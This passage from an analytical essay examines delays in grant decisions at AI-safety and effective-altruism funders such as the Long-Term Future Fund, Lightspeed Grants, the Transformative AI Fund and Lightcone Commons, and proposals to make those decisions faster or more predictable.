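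A funding interruption raised the probability that someone was not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40%, from an implied starting level of 7 or 8%. The increase was about twice as large for trainees, at 6.1 points. About half of the people who stopped working in the US because of a gap appear to have left the country permanently. Those who kept working in the US earned about 20% less than continuously funded peers. Tham and colleagues found no such effect in laboratories with several grants, which suggests that the damage comes from having no other money to pay people during the gap.

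Tham found in *Science, interrupted* that laboratories affected by a funding delay cut their spending by half over the period from three months before the delay to a year after it, and by more than 90% in the worst month. The cuts started before the money stopped, so at least some laboratories seem to have acted on the uncertainty alone.

These studies concern interrupted funding, not slow first decisions, so their numbers don't apply directly to most of the applicants described here. A first-time applicant may still have a job and lose nothing by waiting, while a laboratory has staff to pay from the first day of a gap. The closest match is AI Safety Support, which had already received grants and had to keep operating while it waited for the next one. Independent researchers between grants resemble the single-grant laboratories, but without a university's support. Many are also about as early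 in their careers as the trainees who were affected most.

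## Attempts to make decisions faster or more predictable

When Bergal stepped down as chair of the LTFF, she listed several ways to make the fund more reliable. It could hire more managers. To keep one person from delaying everything, it could appoint a full-time chair or let several senior managers check newer managers' work. It could also go back to grant rounds or become a collection of independent regrantors. She planned to spend her remaining time on hiring and thought she was unlikely to push for anything larger.

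Kagan, the former manager, also wanted a full-time chair. In her experience, managers had a fair amount of power but very little time, training or guidance. She thought the fund should be more willing to hire people with more time and less expertise. Such people might also have been easier to recruit. Bergal admitted she had not been good at persuading researchers to join, because she was not sure they should take time away from their research.

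Other suggestions needed no new staff. After Ivanov's complaint about the EAIF, one commenter called three weeks a very ambitious target even for a full team and proposed a longer one, reasoning that nobody minds hearing early. The commenter also suggested that the fund warn applicants as soon as a case looked slow and tell them when to send a reminder. An applicant to the EAIF asked it to limit applications, saying they would rather wait for a careful evaluation than redraft a proposal every six months.

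### Rounds with a due date

Hepburn, whose nonprofit had run out of money while it waited for the LTFF, proposed an alternative fund that would open for applications and donations on the same day and close to both on day 90. The managers would have a fixed budget and a fixed set of applications, and would only need to rank them. They would have no reason to hold a good application while hoping for more donations, as the LTFF did in 2023, or to reject one in case something better arrived the next week. The fund would also announce a due date for decisions, which Hepburn thought should be "embarrassingly achievable".

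An LTFF manager replied that a fair number of the fund's most valuable grants needed an answer very quickly. Applications also vary greatly in how long they take to evaluate. A round therefore makes people with easy cases wait longer than necessary and forces the fund to reject some good projects that it cannot finish evaluating in time.

Hepburn accepted this, and said he had sometimes been glad of a quick decision himself. He argued that different funds should serve different needs. The LTFF used one application form for urgent requests, routine requests and those that needed a long investigation, so it could not tell applicants anything specific about timing. A fund with rounds could turn urgent cases away. That works if another funder will take them, but funders with rounds have usually added their own fast track.

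He also advised applicants to set their own deadline and withdraw the next day if they had heard nothing. Withdrawing ends the uncertainty but gives up any remaining chance of a grant, so it mostly suits people who have something else to do.

### Certainty, speed and published averages

Hepburn would rather expect a decision in 90 days and get it in 85 than expect one in 30 days and get it in 35. This is hard to accept for someone living on savings. An applicant spending $4,000 a month would need about $6,600 to cover the additional 50 days, but only about $660 to cover a five-day overrun. EA Funds wrote in 2026 that some projects might not happen at all without quick funding.

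Hepburn's argument is stronger when the applicant has a salary, or when nobody knows how late the answer will be. The decision on Ivanov's application was 105 days overdue when he went public, and for much of that time the fund led him to expect news within days or weeks. If the fund had told him in October to expect an answer in March, he could have kept taking clients.

Hepburn also thinks published averages make waiting worse. If the average response time is 30 days, an applicant on day 35 can't tell whether to send a reminder, because the decision isn't technically late. He compared this to a taxi app that shows the worldwide average wait but not where your driver is.

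Some commenters wanted more statistics. One suggested publishing the share of decisions made within 3 weeks, 12 weeks and so on, so that people with slow cases would know they were in the slowest group and wouldn't think the fund had missed a deadline. Another said that without the full distribution of decision times, people could not make an informed choice about whether to apply.

Suppose six of ten applicants hear after 20 days, two after 60 and two after 200. Someone still waiting on day 30 learns little from the median of 20 days. If she knew the whole distribution, she could work out that half of the remaining applicants will hear on day 60 and half on day 200, so she should expect to wait another 100 days on average. That would give her a reason to look for contract work. She still wouldn't know which half she was in, though the manager handling her case often would.

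### Lightspeed Grants

Habryka, the LTFF manager, also runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong. In June 2023 he announced a funding programme in *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. He wrote that applicants could wait months for existing funders, often without updates, and that donors delayed each other by waiting to see whether someone else would pay first.

Lightspeed dealt with the second problem by using the S-Process, a method that the Survival and Flourishing Fund already used. Each of about five evaluators ranked the projects and estimated how much good additional money would do at each one. The funders read the evaluators' reasoning and chose how much money each evaluator would direct. Software then worked out the grants:

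1. It spent each evaluator's budget as if no other evaluator existed.
2. Where several evaluators had picked the same project, it split the cost and refunded the rest. If four of them had each given a project $1,000, the project kept $1,000 and each evaluator got $750 back.
3. It spent the refunds on each evaluator's next choices, and repeated the process until almost nothing was left to refund.

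With this method, a donor gains little by waiting for others to go first. But Hepburn thought it was a strange choice for a fast fund, because the software cannot produce a result until everyone has entered their numbers.

For urgent cases, Lightspeed offered speculation grants, which it called venture grants. A group of people who already had budgets from the Survival and Flourishing Fund could each approve an application immediately. The evaluators later judged how much good each grant had done and raised or lowered the approver's future budget. This can be very fast for an applicant whom one of these people wants to fund, but everyone else still has to wait for the round.

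Lightspeed closed to applications on July 6. It had promised an answer within 14 days to people who chose the fast track, and around the start of August to everyone else. On July 29, it emailed more than 200 people who had asked for both options to say that the time for venture grants was over and that they would probably get a final decision on August 14. When the email went out, even people who had applied on the last day had been waiting for 23 days.

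Habryka later recalled that Lightspeed had told everyone within two weeks whether they would get a speculation grant, and had announced the round's decisions on time or perhaps a week or two late. If the July email was the first message these people received, which it may not have been, Lightspeed broke its 14-day promise to all of them. The main decision date slipped by up to two weeks, but August 14 was only 39 days after applications closed.

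Hepburn remembered the decisions taking much longer than expected, but he praised Lightspeed for handling the delay well and for having given a clear date. One applicant, however, waited several months, assumed he had been rejected, and eventually asked in public. Lightspeed checked its records and found that its August 8 email to him had bounced.

Lightspeed received about 600 requests totalling roughly $150 million. It had planned to give away $5 million, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) reported final recommendations of $9.62 million, in two tranches. More than twenty recipients got nothing in the first tranche and something in the second. This fits Habryka's account that extra money arrived late and allowed Lightspeed to reverse some rejections. Even a round with a fixed budget, then, does not always produce final decisions by the due date.

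Lightspeed did not hold a second round, mainly because nobody was paying for the work. Five evaluators received $20,000 each, and Lightcone's staff spent about eight months of working time on the round, much of it Habryka's. He estimated that continuing would require around $500,000 a year, or about 5% of the grant money if there were one round of the same size each year. Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone that it would fund only the work on LessWrong, and soon stopped funding that too. FTX was also suing Lightcone, which made it awkward to distribute millions of dollars.

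### The LTFF's round of early 2025

The LTFF tried going back to grant rounds in the first quarter of 2025. In *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*, the fund set an application deadline of February 15, promised decisions by March 31 and expected to pay most grants by April 30. It wanted to give applicants predictable dates and to reset its funding bar after a year in which the number of good projects had grown and flexible money had become scarcer.

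How long people waited depended mostly on when they applied. If the fund used all the time it had allowed itself, someone who applied on December 20 would wait 101 days, and someone who applied on the deadline would wait 44. Even 44 days is longer than the LTFF's published median of 29 days under rolling applications, so the round probably made the typical wait longer, though it gave applicants a date by which to expect a decision.

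People already in the queue could wait longer. The fund aimed to contact all of them before February 1, but it planned to move most of the promising applications into the round, so someone who had applied on October 1 could wait 181 days. The fund did say it would tell these people when to expect an answer, which it had not done when it put applications on hold in 2023.

The fund again offered a fast track, with a higher bar for funding. One applicant reported that the application link was broken. The fund repaired it, but someone else then got the same error and asked for another way to reach the fast track. The form also required grants to end by August 31, 2025, which would have left only four or five months of work after payment. Applicants asked whether this applied to the round and whether they would have to return unspent money. The fund replied that it had just lifted the restriction,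 but the form still showed the old date for a while.

Public sources don't make clear whether the fund met its March 31 deadline, or when it went back to deciding applications one at a time. In 2026 Parikh described the LTFF as a place where people could apply at any time, but that doesn't show that it had gone back to individual decisions, because the form had also stayed open during the trial, with late applications moved to the next round.

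### The LTFF closes and a full-time team takes over

The LTFF closed in August 2026. Parikh, its head, said this was because he and the other managers had other work that they thought was more valuable, and because other funders had by then set up large AI safety programmes. He also said that some of the grants he found most exciting, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that EA Funds belongs to. Over time this had narrowed what he was willing to consider. Legal problems had also caused delays, but his main objection was that they limited what he could fund. He did not give slow decisions as a reason for the closure.

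EA Funds opened a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, with about $1 million of the LTFF's money. The new fund is always open to applications and typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals and new projects, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Unlike the LTFF, it has a full-time team. Lowe Lundin, who previously ran an AI grant programme at another foundation, heads the fund, and EA Funds was hiring a second grantmaker.

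This is close to what Bergal and Kagan proposed in 2023, and it should shorten the usual wait because the team no longer has to fit applications around another job. Parikh agreed that small grants benefit from dedicated staff, but he doubted that full-time grantmaking is a good way to develop deep views about the field. The LTFF had deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations. If Parikh is right, the new fund could make faster but somewhat worse decisions. Asking outside experts about difficult cases could help, though waiting for their replies was one of the things that slowed the LTFF down.

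The new fund has not published a target response time. EA Funds wrote that it would not give numbers "before we can stand behind them" and warned that decisions would be slower in the first few months. It promised to publish actual figures in quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, and asked people to judge it by those.

This caution is welcome after the LTFF's eight-week promise, but it leaves early applicants without any date, and Hepburn would probably say that quarterly averages won't help them much. The fund could avoid both problems by giving each applicant an individual estimate after a first look at the application. That would only require a manager who updates the estimate when it changes, not a reliable average.

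### Lightcone Commons

Up to three quarters of the LTFF's remaining money stayed under the control of its old managers, who planned to distribute it mainly through Habryka's next project. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), he announced a platform where many donors can fund projects together using a version of the S-Process. Most people with an open LTFF application did not have to reapply, because Lightcone imported the applications of those who had given permission.

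Unlike Lightspeed, the platform charges fees. Funders pay 3% to Lightcone and 2% to the evaluators on top of each grant, so a $50,000 grant costs them an extra $2,500. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. At the full rate, Lightcone would receive $450,000 to $750,000 from that round, about what he had thought Lightspeed needed for a year. The real figure will be lower, since large funders pay reduced fees and Lightcone waived its fees for the LTFF's contribution of around $2 million.

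Applications for the first round closed on August 23, with decisions due by October 23. After that, Habryka planned a round every three months, with applications due two months before decisions. One commenter objected that people would wait two to five months, longer than with other major funders. If applications arrive steadily, the average wait is 3.5 months, with 1.5 months before the deadline and two months after it.

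Habryka replied that only the first round needed an early deadline, and that the average wait would later be about two months. By the same formula, that gives the evaluators about two weeks to assess the last applications that arrive. He hoped to switch to monthly rounds in early 2027 and cut the average wait to two or three weeks, which would give the evaluators a week at most. This seems possible only if they keep their rankings up to date between rounds.

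Evaluators may be able to decide faster because Lightcone has reduced their work. Its staff read and rate every application when it arrives, and evaluators get AI tools. They don't have to read everything or attend meetings, and Habryka estimated that they would need at least 20 to 30 hours per round once they had started. However, some applicants may be turned down without any evaluator having looked closely at their project.

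The platform also has its own kind of speculation grant. Suppose a donor gives someone a budget for quick grants, and that person immediately gives $10,000 to a project. If the next round awards the project $30,000, the first $10,000 goes back into the quick-grant budget and the project receives the other $20,000. The person can support a project early without using up the budget, as long as the project is later funded in the round. Habryka expected few such grants in the first round, but he wanted most successful applicants to eventually receive at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying.

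By November 14, Lightcone Commons had announced on its website that it had decided the first round's grants. If it missed the October 23 date, it did so by at most 22 days. The decision could have taken longer, because every funder had to approve the final allocation, and if one made a change, all the others could then make changes too. Habryka thought it very unlikely that the funders would get stuck in a cycle of changes, but said that if they did, he would arrange a compromise or remove a funder from the round.

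In mid-November, Lightcone Commons' application page, *Apply for funding*, listed no deadline or decision date for the next round. The launch post had said that people who missed the August deadline would hear by about January 23, 2027, a wait of about 152 days for someone who applied on August 24. Adding that date to the application page would not shorten the wait, but new applicants would know about it before they applied.
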